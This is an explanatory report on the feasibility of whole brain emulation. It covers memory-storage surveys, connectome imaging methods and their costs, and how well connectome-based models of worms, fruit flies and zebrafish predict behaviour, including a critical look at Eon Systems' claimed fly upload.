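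Artificial ears are weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. The user's brain learns to make sense of the implant's crude signal, but an emulation would have no healthy brain to compensate for its errors. Selection also doesn't always produce tidy designs. In the 1990s, the engineer Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a chip to tell two tones apart, and the resulting circuit relied on physical quirks of that particular chip, including parts with no obvious connection to the output. However, Thompson's circuit evolved on one chip in one laboratory, while brains have had to keep working through fevers, injuries and genetic differences. Hanson is therefore probably right to expect a brain's function to be better insulated from such quirks.

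The weak step in Jones's argument is the inference that because molecules carry out the brain's processing, a model must simulate them. Builders might need to measure the molecules at a synapse but not simulate them. Once they know how many receptors of each type the synapse has, a fairly simple equation might describe its response.

Jones's objection is stronger when applied to learning. If synapses change through reactions that no simple equation can summarise, builders might need a molecular model of plasticity even though they could do without one for signalling. Jones also sets a higher standard than Bostrom, because he requires a simulation that accurately predicts a particular person's future behaviour. He could therefore be right that nobody will be uploaded, even if a cruder emulation can do useful work.

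### Brain damage and drugs

Brains can survive a great deal of damage. People who lose large pieces of brain to injury or surgery can often still speak and reason. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on neurons in the visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles. Researchers cut off whole dendritic branches, destroying thousands of synapses, and the angles the neurons responded to did not change significantly.

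Small chemical changes can have much broader effects. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories. Antidepressants that act on serotonin can change a person's mood and sometimes their personality.

An emulation's errors would probably be more like the effects of a drug than those of an injury, because a mistaken rule for how synapses strengthen would apply throughout the emulated brain. An injury removes some tissue but leaves the rest working by the correct rules, so evidence that patients can function after losing part of the brain gives only limited reassurance about an emulation that is slightly wrong everywhere.

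Hanson, however, argues that people on moderate doses of drugs can still do most jobs, so an emulation that behaved like a mildly drugged person would be good enough to replace most workers. This is a fair point about short periods of work, but people choose doses they can tolerate, and a builder's mistakes may not be so mild. Errors in plasticity can also accumulate, since each change in a synapse affects the activity that causes the next one. In a fast emulation, a drift that would take a year in a person could happen within hours.

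### What neuroscientists think

Jones also points out that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity of a living one. This may not matter much for long-term memory. Surgeons sometimes cool patients deeply and stop their circulation until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients still have their old memories when they wake. Recent thoughts would probably be lost. The surviving memories must be stored in something stable, but what that is remains an open question.

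Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed neuroscientists on this question between August and October 2024. Of the 312 who responded, 33 were experts on engrams (the physical traces of memories) and 279 were people listed in the abstracts of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Only 230 finished the survey. The response rates were low, at 12.1 percent for the engram experts and 7.3 percent for the conference group, but the invitation did not mention emulation, so emulation enthusiasts should have had less reason to respond.

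In a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 70.5 percent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. When McKenzie and colleagues put the same statement to people who work on preserving humans for future revival, 17 of 21 agreed. The consensus is weaker than these figures suggest, because a majority in the first survey also said that reading out a memory would require measuring at least some types and locations of individual biomolecules. The two answers are compatible, since measuring a synapse's strength may require looking at molecules.

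The respondents were more divided about whether anyone could read a memory from structure alone. When asked whether at least one specific memory, such as a route through a maze, could in principle be extracted from a static snapshot of an entire brain, including its biomolecules, 45.6 percent agreed and 32.1 percent disagreed. The survey also asked about a brain preserved under ideal conditions, with chemicals that fix its structure before deep cooling. The median estimate was a 41 percent chance that such a brain would hold enough information to decode some long-term memories, though answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. The median was 30 percent among engram experts and 50 percent among the conference group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

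The respondents then estimated the chance that a preserved brain could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memory behaviour. The median was 40 percent if builders had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62 percent if they also had detailed recordings from the same animal's brain cells. The difference suggests that many neuroscientists think recordings from a living brain provide information that builders could not recover from its structure, which would make emulation less likely to succeed if the brain was not recorded before death.

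The survey also asked when somebody would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human. These are the median answers:

| Species | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates are rough, partly because respondents chose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125. Some called their own answers on memory "wild speculation". The survey defined an emulation as a copy whose behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's, so the neuroscientists might have given earlier dates for a distorted or generic emulation that could do intellectual work.

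## Scanning a brain and reconstructing its wiring

Researchers have made every complete connectome so far by slicing a dead brain and imaging it with electron microscopes, much as in Bostrom's procedure. The method works for a fruit fly. But a mouse brain has nearly 29,000 times the volume of a fly's, and a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024).

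### From tissue to wiring diagram

Technicians first pump chemicals through the brain's blood vessels to fix proteins and membranes in place before they decay. They then remove the brain and stain it with heavy metals so that cell membranes stand out under an electron microscope. Uneven staining used to be a serious problem in large pieces of tissue, but newer protocols can stain a whole mouse brain.

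The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Researchers therefore usually want voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, of 10 to 20 nanometres. In practice, slices are often 30 to 40 nanometres thick, and the microscope resolves much finer detail within each slice. One automated cutter can produce more than 4,000 small slices a day, but Collins and colleagues calculate that it would need over eight years to slice a mouse brain. Wider blades and more machines would shorten the time.

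Software then aligns the images. At 33 nanometres per slice, one millimetre of axon runs through about 30,000 images, and the tracing program can lose it wherever two neighbouring images don't line up. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best recent methods misalign 0.06 percent of image pairs, which comes to about 18 misalignments per millimetre.

Next, neural networks group the voxels that belong to the same neuron. Doing this by hand took about 11 hours per neuron in early projects. At that rate, one person would have needed nearly 800 working years to trace a fruit fly's 140,000 neurons. Sebastian Seung, who co-led the fly project, says in UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* that nobody could have reconstructed the whole wiring diagram by hand.

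The software makes two kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into several pieces, and a merge joins different neurons together. Human proofreaders find and correct these errors by following the neurons through the images. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and has more branches.

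### Electrons, swollen tissue, barcodes and X-rays

Electron microscopes easily resolve synapses, but they are slow. Manufacturers speed them up by splitting the beam so that one machine can image many patches of a slice at once. The fastest have 91 beams and can image 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate a sustained rate of 100 to 200 million voxels a second, after allowing for downtime and sample changes. The images are greyscale and show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry.

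A light microscope can use coloured labels to show particular proteins, but it normally can't separate points closer than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy overcomes this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart fairly evenly. If the tissue expands sixteenfold, two points that were 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, and an ordinary light microscope can tell them apart.

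In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues used sixteenfold expansion to trace all the neurons in a small block of mouse cortex. Their method, LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), resolved about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. Imaging about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours. They traced the neurons with the same kind of software and human proofreading that electron microscopists use, and got similar accuracy. Antibody labels in the same tissue distinguished excitatory from inhibitory synapses and revealed gap junctions, which electron microscopes often miss. The team also trained a model to predict where some synaptic proteins were from the structural image alone, which could reduce the number of labels a larger project needs.

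Protein barcoding makes tracing easier by giving neurons different labels. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, calls its version PRISM. Viruses carry the genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron produces its own combination. Software can then match two pieces of an axon even when they are hundreds of micrometres apart. In mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single colour.

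Barcoding requires the viruses to infect neurons while the brain is alive, so emulating a particular person would require that person to accept gene therapy throughout the brain before death. The best virus that Zanichelli and colleagues mention for delivery through the blood reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. The barcodes would also repeat, because even 25 proteins, each present or absent, give only about 34 million combinations for 86 billion neurons. Repeats may be tolerable, since software could usually distinguish neurons that share a barcode by their positions.

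X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue, which would avoid most of the slicing. In 2023, Bosch and colleagues resolved single synapses with X-rays, but only in very small samples that they had frozen and embedded in radiation-resistant resin. A collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to image an entire human brain at 300 nanometres using synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays. It has reached one cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to cover a human brain in a little over two years, but 300 nanometres is too coarse to trace the wiring. Reducing the voxels to 10 nanometres would multiply their number by 27,000, so at the same number of voxels per second the scan would take about 60,000 years.

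| Method | Resolution in brain tissue | Speed | Chemistry it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | A few nanometres within a slice; slices usually 30 to 40 nanometres thick | 100 to 200 million voxels a second on the best machines | Very little |
| Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | About 20 nanometres sideways, 50 in depth | 17 million voxels a second | Selected proteins, including markers of synapse type |
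| Protein barcoding (PRISM) | Coarser than LICONN, with fivefold expansion | Slowed by repeated rounds of staining and imaging | Neuron identity and selected synaptic proteins |
| X-ray imaging | Under 40 nanometres in tiny samples; 300 planned for a whole human brain | One cubic millimetre a minute at the coarse setting | Mainly differences in density |

Expansion microscopy looks the most promising of these methods for emulation because it can capture the brain's chemistry as well as its wiring, and builders need both. But it is less proven on large pieces of tissue than any of the others except X-rays.

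### Mouse and human maps

By late 2026, the largest complete wiring diagrams still came from fruit flies. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, presented a map of a male fly's central nervous system, which is the size of a poppy seed. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes it as the first connectome of a full central nervous system with the brain and nerve cord intact.

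The best-known mammalian map comes from MICrONS, a consortium that formed in 2016 and published its main results in 2025. It covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. Before killing the mouse, the researchers recorded the activity of neurons in that block so they could compare it with the neurons' connections. Software traced the entire block, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 axons, belonging to roughly 2 percent of its neurons. Most of the map is therefore a draft in which a long axon may stop too early or be wrongly joined to another neuron's.

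The next mouse projects are about ten times larger. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started BRAIN CONNECTS, a five-year, $150 million programme of 11 projects. One team, led by Harvard, aimed to map 10 cubic millimetres of hippocampus, and another, led by the Allen Institute, is imaging up to 10 cubic millimetres of a circuit that links the cortex with deeper areas. Each volume is 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain. Changes in NIH priorities seem to have disrupted the Harvard project's funding in early 2025, though the technical work apparently continued. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* lists a 2024 award for another group that hopes to work up from the first complete vertebrate connectomes to the mouse.

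A MICrONS researcher quoted in Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today* said that his colleagues could already show a centimetre-sized section of a mouse hemisphere at the same resolution as the millimetre block. This shows that the microscopes can handle large sections, but no one can trace neurons through a volume with only one section.

Brain maps in the news are often much coarser than a wiring diagram of individual synapses. Liu (2026), in *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成*, reported the most detailed map yet of the mouse motor cortex. Researchers used 547 tracing experiments to divide the region into 16 subregions. Their map shows which areas send signals to which others, but not individual synapses.

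The largest human sample at synaptic resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Surgeons removed it from the temporal cortex of a patient with epilepsy. Shapson-Coe and colleagues imaged it over 326 days and published the result in 2024. Their software found about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, but the first release contained only 104 proofread cells.

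### The price of a neuron

The original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron, including preparation, imaging, tracing and proofreading. That lower figure applies to small animals with small neurons. For a single large neuron from mouse cortex, proofreading alone costs about $400 if proofreaders are paid $10 an hour, and up to $1,000 through a commercial service.

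Even at $100 per neuron, a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, shows a trend toward about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the cost to $70 million for a mouse and $86 billion for a human. The trend is weak evidence for such a large drop because it is based on very few completed projects, none of them on a mammal.

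Most of the expense comes from proofreading. In 2023, Wellcome, a British research charity, estimated the cost and time needed to map an entire mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to Schons's summary of the report, imaging would cost $200 to $300 million, with 20 microscopes running for about five years, and proofreading would cost $7 to $21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years. E11 Bio puts proofreading at more than 95 percent of the total, but the figures it adapts from Wellcome, which include $800 million for alignment and tracing, give 86 to 95 percent.

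Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the manual work would take about 100,000 person-years and says that this must be reduced. The estimate averages about three hours for each of 70 million neurons. This is far below the 40 hours needed for a large cortical neuron, partly because many neurons, especially in the cerebellum, are tiny.

In 2025, Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, software that proposes many ways of joining neuron fragments and uses a second model to judge whether each result is shaped like a real neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If those are hours of human work, a mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years, far fewer than Wellcome's 100,000, and a human brain would still take about 9 million person-years.

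Without such software, proofreading a whole human brain would take about 300 billion person-hours, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong. The estimate is based on the three and a half hours that experts spent on each neuron in the human sample. That may understate the work for cortical neurons, because the sample was only 170 micrometres thick and cut off most of their long axons. Software therefore has to do practically all the proofreading for human brains. Schons reports that many experts expect to solve this in the near term, and recent progress in AI makes that easy to believe.

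Schons once found brain emulation absurd because of the Wellcome figures. He now thinks that expansion, barcodes and automated proofreading could produce a full mouse map in about five years for $100 million. Later in the same essay, he estimates that the first mouse connectome will cost in the low hundreds of millions, which seems safer because nobody has combined the three methods at scale. He extrapolates a cost of about $100 billion for the first human connectome.

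### How many microscope-years?

If software makes proofreading cheap, imaging becomes the main cost. A microscope-year is one microscope running for one year. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about twenty 91-beam electron microscopes would need roughly four years to scan a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, or 80 microscope-years. The figure comes from dividing the number of 10-nanometre voxels by a sustained speed of 200 million a second:

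500 mm³ ÷ (10 nm)³ = 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels

5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 10⁸ per second) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 years

A human brain is 2,400 times larger than a mouse brain, so scanning one would take about 190,000 microscope-years. The mouse scan is a projection, though the LessWrong memo describes it as if it had already happened. Nobody had mapped a whole mouse brain when the memo appeared.

The projection is also optimistic because it uses the top of the range for sustained speed, and half that speed would double the result. Elsewhere in their report, Zanichelli and colleagues say that scanning a mouse brain in five years at the pace of the Allen Institute project would require 40 to 50 microscopes, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. Collins and colleagues calculated 438 microscope-years from the time the human sample took. The microscope used for that sample had fewer beams and recorded smaller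 voxels, which explains much of the difference.

Faster optics could reduce the total far more than small improvements to electron microscopes. At LICONN's demonstrated speed, imaging a human brain would take about 940,000 microscope-years, which is more than the electron-microscope projection. But LICONN used a standard microscope that reads 17 million voxels a second. ExA-SPIM, a light microscope built for large pieces of expanded tissue, reads 946 million, about 56 times as many. If a microscope could reach that speed at LICONN's resolution, the total would fall to about 17,000 microscope-years.

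| Imaging method | Mouse brain, microscope-years | Human brain, microscope-years |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, at the speed of the human sample | 438 | 1,050,000 |
| 91-beam electron microscope, projected | 80 | 190,000 |
| LICONN, at its demonstrated speed | 390 | 940,000 |
| LICONN's resolution at ExA-SPIM's speed, hypothetical | 7 | 17,000 |
| 4.5-fold expansion with a fast light-sheet microscope, hypothetical | 4.7 | 11,000 |

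In the last row, Collins and colleagues combined one group's microscope with an amount of expansion that group had not used. The row above it has a bigger problem. ExA-SPIM is fast partly because its images are coarse, and Collins and colleagues calculate that even with 24-fold expansion, its voxels would correspond to about 42 by 42 by 104 nanometres of original tissue, which is probably too coarse for tracing. Someone would have to build a microscope that was as fast but much sharper.

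If someone did, and each machine cost no more than ExA-SPIM's $175,000 to $250,000, the 17,000 machines needed to scan a human brain in a year would cost $3 to $4 billion. Scanning it in five years with electron microscopes would require 38,000 of them. At $4 million each, the price of the machine that scanned the human sample, they would cost about $150 billion.

These totals leave out much of the work. A human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long, so technicians would have to cut it up, and in 2024 Collins and colleagues said that no proper method existed for sectioning tissue before or after expansion. Repeated rounds of staining for different proteins would multiply the imaging time. Storage is less of an obstacle. With 18-nanometre voxels, the raw images of a human brain would fill about 206 exabytes, and the hard disks to hold them would cost roughly $2.3 billion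 at 2023 prices. Compression can shrink such images up to 128-fold without noticeably harming the tracing.

Collins and colleagues conclude that an electron-microscope map of a human brain is unlikely for a very long time. They think a map made with tissue expansion and light microscopes might be feasible in 25 to 50 years, but call this highly uncertain.

### Why not scan a living brain?

All these methods need a dead brain, and most of them destroy it. Scanning a living person would be far more attractive, but physical limits seem to rule out every known way of seeing single synapses in a living brain. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can resolve individual cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres, and the middle of a human brain is more than 40 millimetres from the surface. Electron beams work only on very thin samples or exposed surfaces. X-rays can reach the middle,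 but the dose needed to resolve synapses can damage even preserved tissue. Magnetic resonance imaging is harmless and covers the whole brain, but it can't resolve single neurons.

A living brain also moves with every heartbeat and breath, and some of its synapses change within hours. A scan that took a year would combine connections from different days into a wiring diagram that never matched the brain at any one time. Someone may still invent a suitable scanner, but it would need to work on a principle that no current method uses.

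Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its structure. Researchers can divide slices of preserved tissue among many microscopes and take years to image them. To record activity, they have to reach all the neurons in a living brain at the same time and measure each one often enough to catch its spikes. Schons assumes 200 measurements a second for each neuron, which comes to 14 billion a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. The largest optical recordings he describes cover a million cells about 20 times a second. Recording a whole mouse brain would require 700 times as many measurements a second, and a human brain 860,000 times as many.

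Indicators that track a neuron's voltage directly can show single spikes, but they give a much weaker signal than the slower indicators that track calcium. Researchers compensate with brighter light, which damages the cells and usually limits a session to minutes.

Researchers can't currently use these optical methods in people, because they would first have to modify the neurons genetically. They use electrodes instead, mostly in patients who are already having brain surgery. In one study of eight patients, a single probe recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, typically for 10 to 20 minutes.

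## What emulations of worms, fish and flies have shown

Nobody can record every neuron in a mammal's brain, so anyone who emulates one will have to infer from its structure how most of its neurons behave. Small animals are the best place to test whether this works, because researchers can build a model from an animal's wiring and compare it with living animals of the same species. So far, wiring has predicted a surprising amount about a few circuits in the fruit fly but rather little about the worm *C. elegans*.

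### Forty years with the worm's wiring

White and colleagues published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, after a 15-year project in which they traced neurons on printed micrographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions among 302 neurons. Their diagram combined data from five animals. Later maps of single worms showed that as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

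Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the lack of a convincing worm emulation mainly to missing measurements. Few of the worm's neurons seem to fire spikes. The rest pass on voltages that rise and fall smoothly, so a modeller needs to know how each cell converts its inputs into an output. Measuring this with an electrode means cutting the worm open and holding it still, and researchers have done it for only a small number of cells. Optical recording is easier, but the worm's constant bending makes its neurons hard to track. One of the larger datasets covers about 60 worms for 16 minutes each, with roughly 150 neurons measured less than twice a second.

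The early projects started before most of these tools were ready. Dalrymple's project, Nemaload, ended in 2013. OpenWorm, a community effort launched in 2011, built detailed models of the worm's neurons and body but had to borrow many ion-channel values from other species. In its simulation, signals ran only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm could crawl but couldn't react to anything it met.

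BAAIWorm, a worm simulation that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, contains detailed models of 136 neurons, with 14 types of ion channel, in a simulated body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm senses its surroundings as it moves, and it zigzags toward food much as a real worm does.

The worm's wiring alone did not produce this behaviour. According to an extract from the paper, reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, the model was at first accurate only in structure and lacked realistic activity across the network. The team then adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings. They did not strictly require the signs to match the worm's neurotransmitters, so a synapse that excites in the animal might inhibit in the model.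 After this fitting, the mean squared error was 0.076, which means a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1.

BAAIWorm shows that a network wired like the worm's nervous system can steer toward food if someone chooses suitable connection strengths. Many other sets of strengths might work equally well, and the team could check its single-neuron models against electrode recordings for only five cells.

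### Measuring where the signals go

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested the link between wiring and function much more directly. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded what the others did. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head.

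They compared these measurements with a model based on the connectome, which used gene expression to infer whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory and made common assumptions about timing. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other, and pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But the model's R² was below zero, meaning it predicted the size of the responses less accurately than always guessing the average would have.

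Unknown connection strengths explain only part of this failure. When the team fitted only the strengths and signs of the existing connections to their own measurements, agreement improved but was still poor. They then tested mutant worms that can't release certain chemicals outside the synapses. Signals in these worms matched the wiring somewhat better, which suggests that some signals in normal worms bypass the wiring.

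Some of the bypassing signals took effect in less than a second. This weakens Dalrymple's argument that fast processing must happen in membranes and synapses because chemicals diffuse too slowly. The finding may matter less for people, since a worm is only about 50 micrometres across and its chemicals don't have far to travel.

The experiment somewhat understates how well the wiring predicts neural responses. Randi and colleagues had to immobilise the worms, and the engineered animals were less active than normal ones. The same stimulus also often produced different responses on different trials, which no model could have fully predicted. But the measured map of signals predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did, so it contains information that the wiring lacks. Modellers have been slow to use this information, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, from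 September 2026, still simulates the worm without signalling outside the synapses.

### A fly brain built from its connectome

In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synaptic connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used FlyWire data to build a working model of 127,400 neurons. That is about 91 percent of the published total, which just passes Zanichelli and colleagues' threshold for a whole brain.

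Each neuron in the model is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, one of the simplest descriptions of a spiking cell. Its voltage v rises with its input g and otherwise leaks back toward a resting level:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

The resting level V_rest is −52 millivolts. T (20 milliseconds) sets how quickly the voltage fades, and τ (5 milliseconds) sets how quickly the input fades. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. After 1.8 milliseconds, the input to each neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the firing neuron is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire, though fewer are enough when spikes arrive in quick succession.

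The 0.275 millivolts is the only value the team could adjust freely. The rest came from the connectome, earlier work on flies, and software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the microscope images.

The model is drastically simplified. All its neurons have identical electrical properties and no shape. It leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides and internal states such as hunger, and its synapses never change. Every neuron is silent until something excites it, so the model can't show the effect of inhibiting a neuron that would normally be firing in the background.

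Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, which is good evidence that the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

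The researchers then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. Of the 95 types for which it had predicted no movement, 4 produced it. The model was right about 95 percent of the types, but always predicting "no movement" would have been right about 87 percent, because only 14 types produced movement.

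The model's unexpected predictions are more impressive:

- Biologists thought that one class of taste neuron, known as Ir94e, attracted flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.
- Shiu and colleagues used the model to pick out six types of neuron as necessary for the response to water. Silencing five of them in living flies significantly reduced it.
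- Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same grooming neuron, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings agreed. Nobody could have read this off the synapse counts, because it seems to depend on inhibition elsewhere in the circuit.

The model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would not trigger feeding, probably because Phantom works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which was already silent in the model. It also failed to predict the importance of another cell type, Usnea. Neurons need a certain gene to make neuropeptides, and when the team disrupted it only in Usnea, the effect was the same as silencing the cell. Usnea apparently depends on this kind of chemical signalling, which the model leaves out.

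Experiments agreed with 91 percent of the 164 predictions that the team could test. Without the 106 predictions from the proboscis screen, the figure falls to 84 percent, or about 49 out of 58.

The fly study's 91 percent and the worm study's much poorer result come from tests of different difficulty, so they don't show how much more wiring explains in a fly than in a worm. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested yes-or-no predictions, in circuits chosen because biologists already knew where they began and ended. They did not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate. Randi and colleagues scored the size of the response across most of the worm's head, which is much harder to predict. The fly model would probably do much worse on an equivalent test.

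### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Eon Systems' technical account two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest and describes the fly as an integration of existing brain and body models.

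The brain is the model built by Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation with 87 joints that other researchers built from X-ray scans of a fly. When a virtual leg touches sugar, the software activates the sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model and calculates the brain's response. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body, and translates that activity into instructions such as "go forward". The body follows these instructions for 15 milliseconds, and the cycle repeats.

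| Behaviour | What the connectome model computes | What the rest of the system supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity of a neuron type linked to forward speed | All the leg movements, from controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Turning | Activity of two types of steering neuron | The conversion of that activity into a turn |
| Grooming | Whether virtual dust activates the grooming neurons | The movements of the forelegs |
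| Feeding | Whether sugar activates MN9 | The movement of the proboscis |
| Vision | How activity from a separate visual model spreads through the brain | The visual model itself, which so far has little effect on behaviour |

A real fly coordinates its legs with about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon's fly has none of them, because the FlyWire map covers only the brain. Eon also uses only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, and its engineers set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. As Andregg acknowledges, the fly can't form long-term memories, so it would be a frozen emulation even if everything else were right.

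Andregg does not explain how the 91 percent was measured, but it almost certainly comes from Shiu and colleagues' study, in which the same share of 164 predictions held up. If so, it is the accuracy of a brain model without a body, tested mostly on whether activating one type of neuron makes the proboscis move, and not how often the virtual fly behaves like a real one. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gives 95 percent for the earlier model, which matches the result of the proboscis screen alone.

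Critics objected more to the word "uploaded" than to the engineering. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the body model can already walk, groom and feed. Replacing the whole connectome with a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist quoted in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, suspects that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

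In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked, but since worms have no legs, its walking is not evidence that the brain model is right.

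The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join its parts, but Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand. By Eon's account, training did not teach the brain model to walk, because the brain model never had to control the legs. In either case, realistic walking reveals very little about the connectome.

Comparing the model with one that uses a shuffled connectome would be a better test. Shiu and colleagues did this for feeding, and the real wiring performed clearly better, but Eon reports no similar test for the embodied fly. Shiu told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

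Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly connectome as the layout of an artificial neural network and trained it by reinforcement learning to move a simulated fly body. It needed less training than networks with other layouts, so the fly's wiring seems to be a good starting point for learning to control a fly's body. But the trained network is AI rather than an emulation, because only its layout was copied from the fly and its behavior came from training.

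### The male fly and its nerve cord

Future fly models can include the nerve cord as well as the brain. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped about 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly. Seven electron microscopes took 13 months to image the tissue, and proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years. The paper's final version appeared in *Cell* in September 2026. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports another map of a whole fly nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026.

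Including the nerve cord lets a modeller follow signals from the sense organs through the brain to the motor neurons that drive the legs. A successor to Eon's fly could in principle use the fly's own circuits to produce its steps, which would make its walking much better evidence. The modeller would still need other data on the muscles and how they respond to motor neurons.

The map is called "complete" because Berg and colleagues are confident that they proofread essentially every traceable neuron. Their software detected 312 million receiving sites at synapses, but only 40 percent of the connections have both ends attached to a proofread neuron. That leaves the 125 million connections that Januszewski and Jain (2026) give in *A connectomics milestone*. Most of the missing connections probably belong to thin twigs that the software couldn't attach to anything. Earlier fly maps are no more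 complete, and Shiu and colleagues' model worked reasonably well with one of them, so the gaps may do little harm in strong pathways, but nobody knows how much they matter for subtler behaviour.

### Forecasting a fish's brain

The larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent brain, so researchers can record activity across most of it in a living animal. They can then test a model by checking whether it predicts what the brain will do next.

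ZAPBench, which Google researchers and their collaborators released in 2025, is a standard benchmark for such forecasts. It uses recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish as it responds to changing visual scenes. A model receives past activity and forecasts each neuron's activity for roughly the next half minute. Its score is the average error. The first models beat simple baselines but left plenty of room for improvement.

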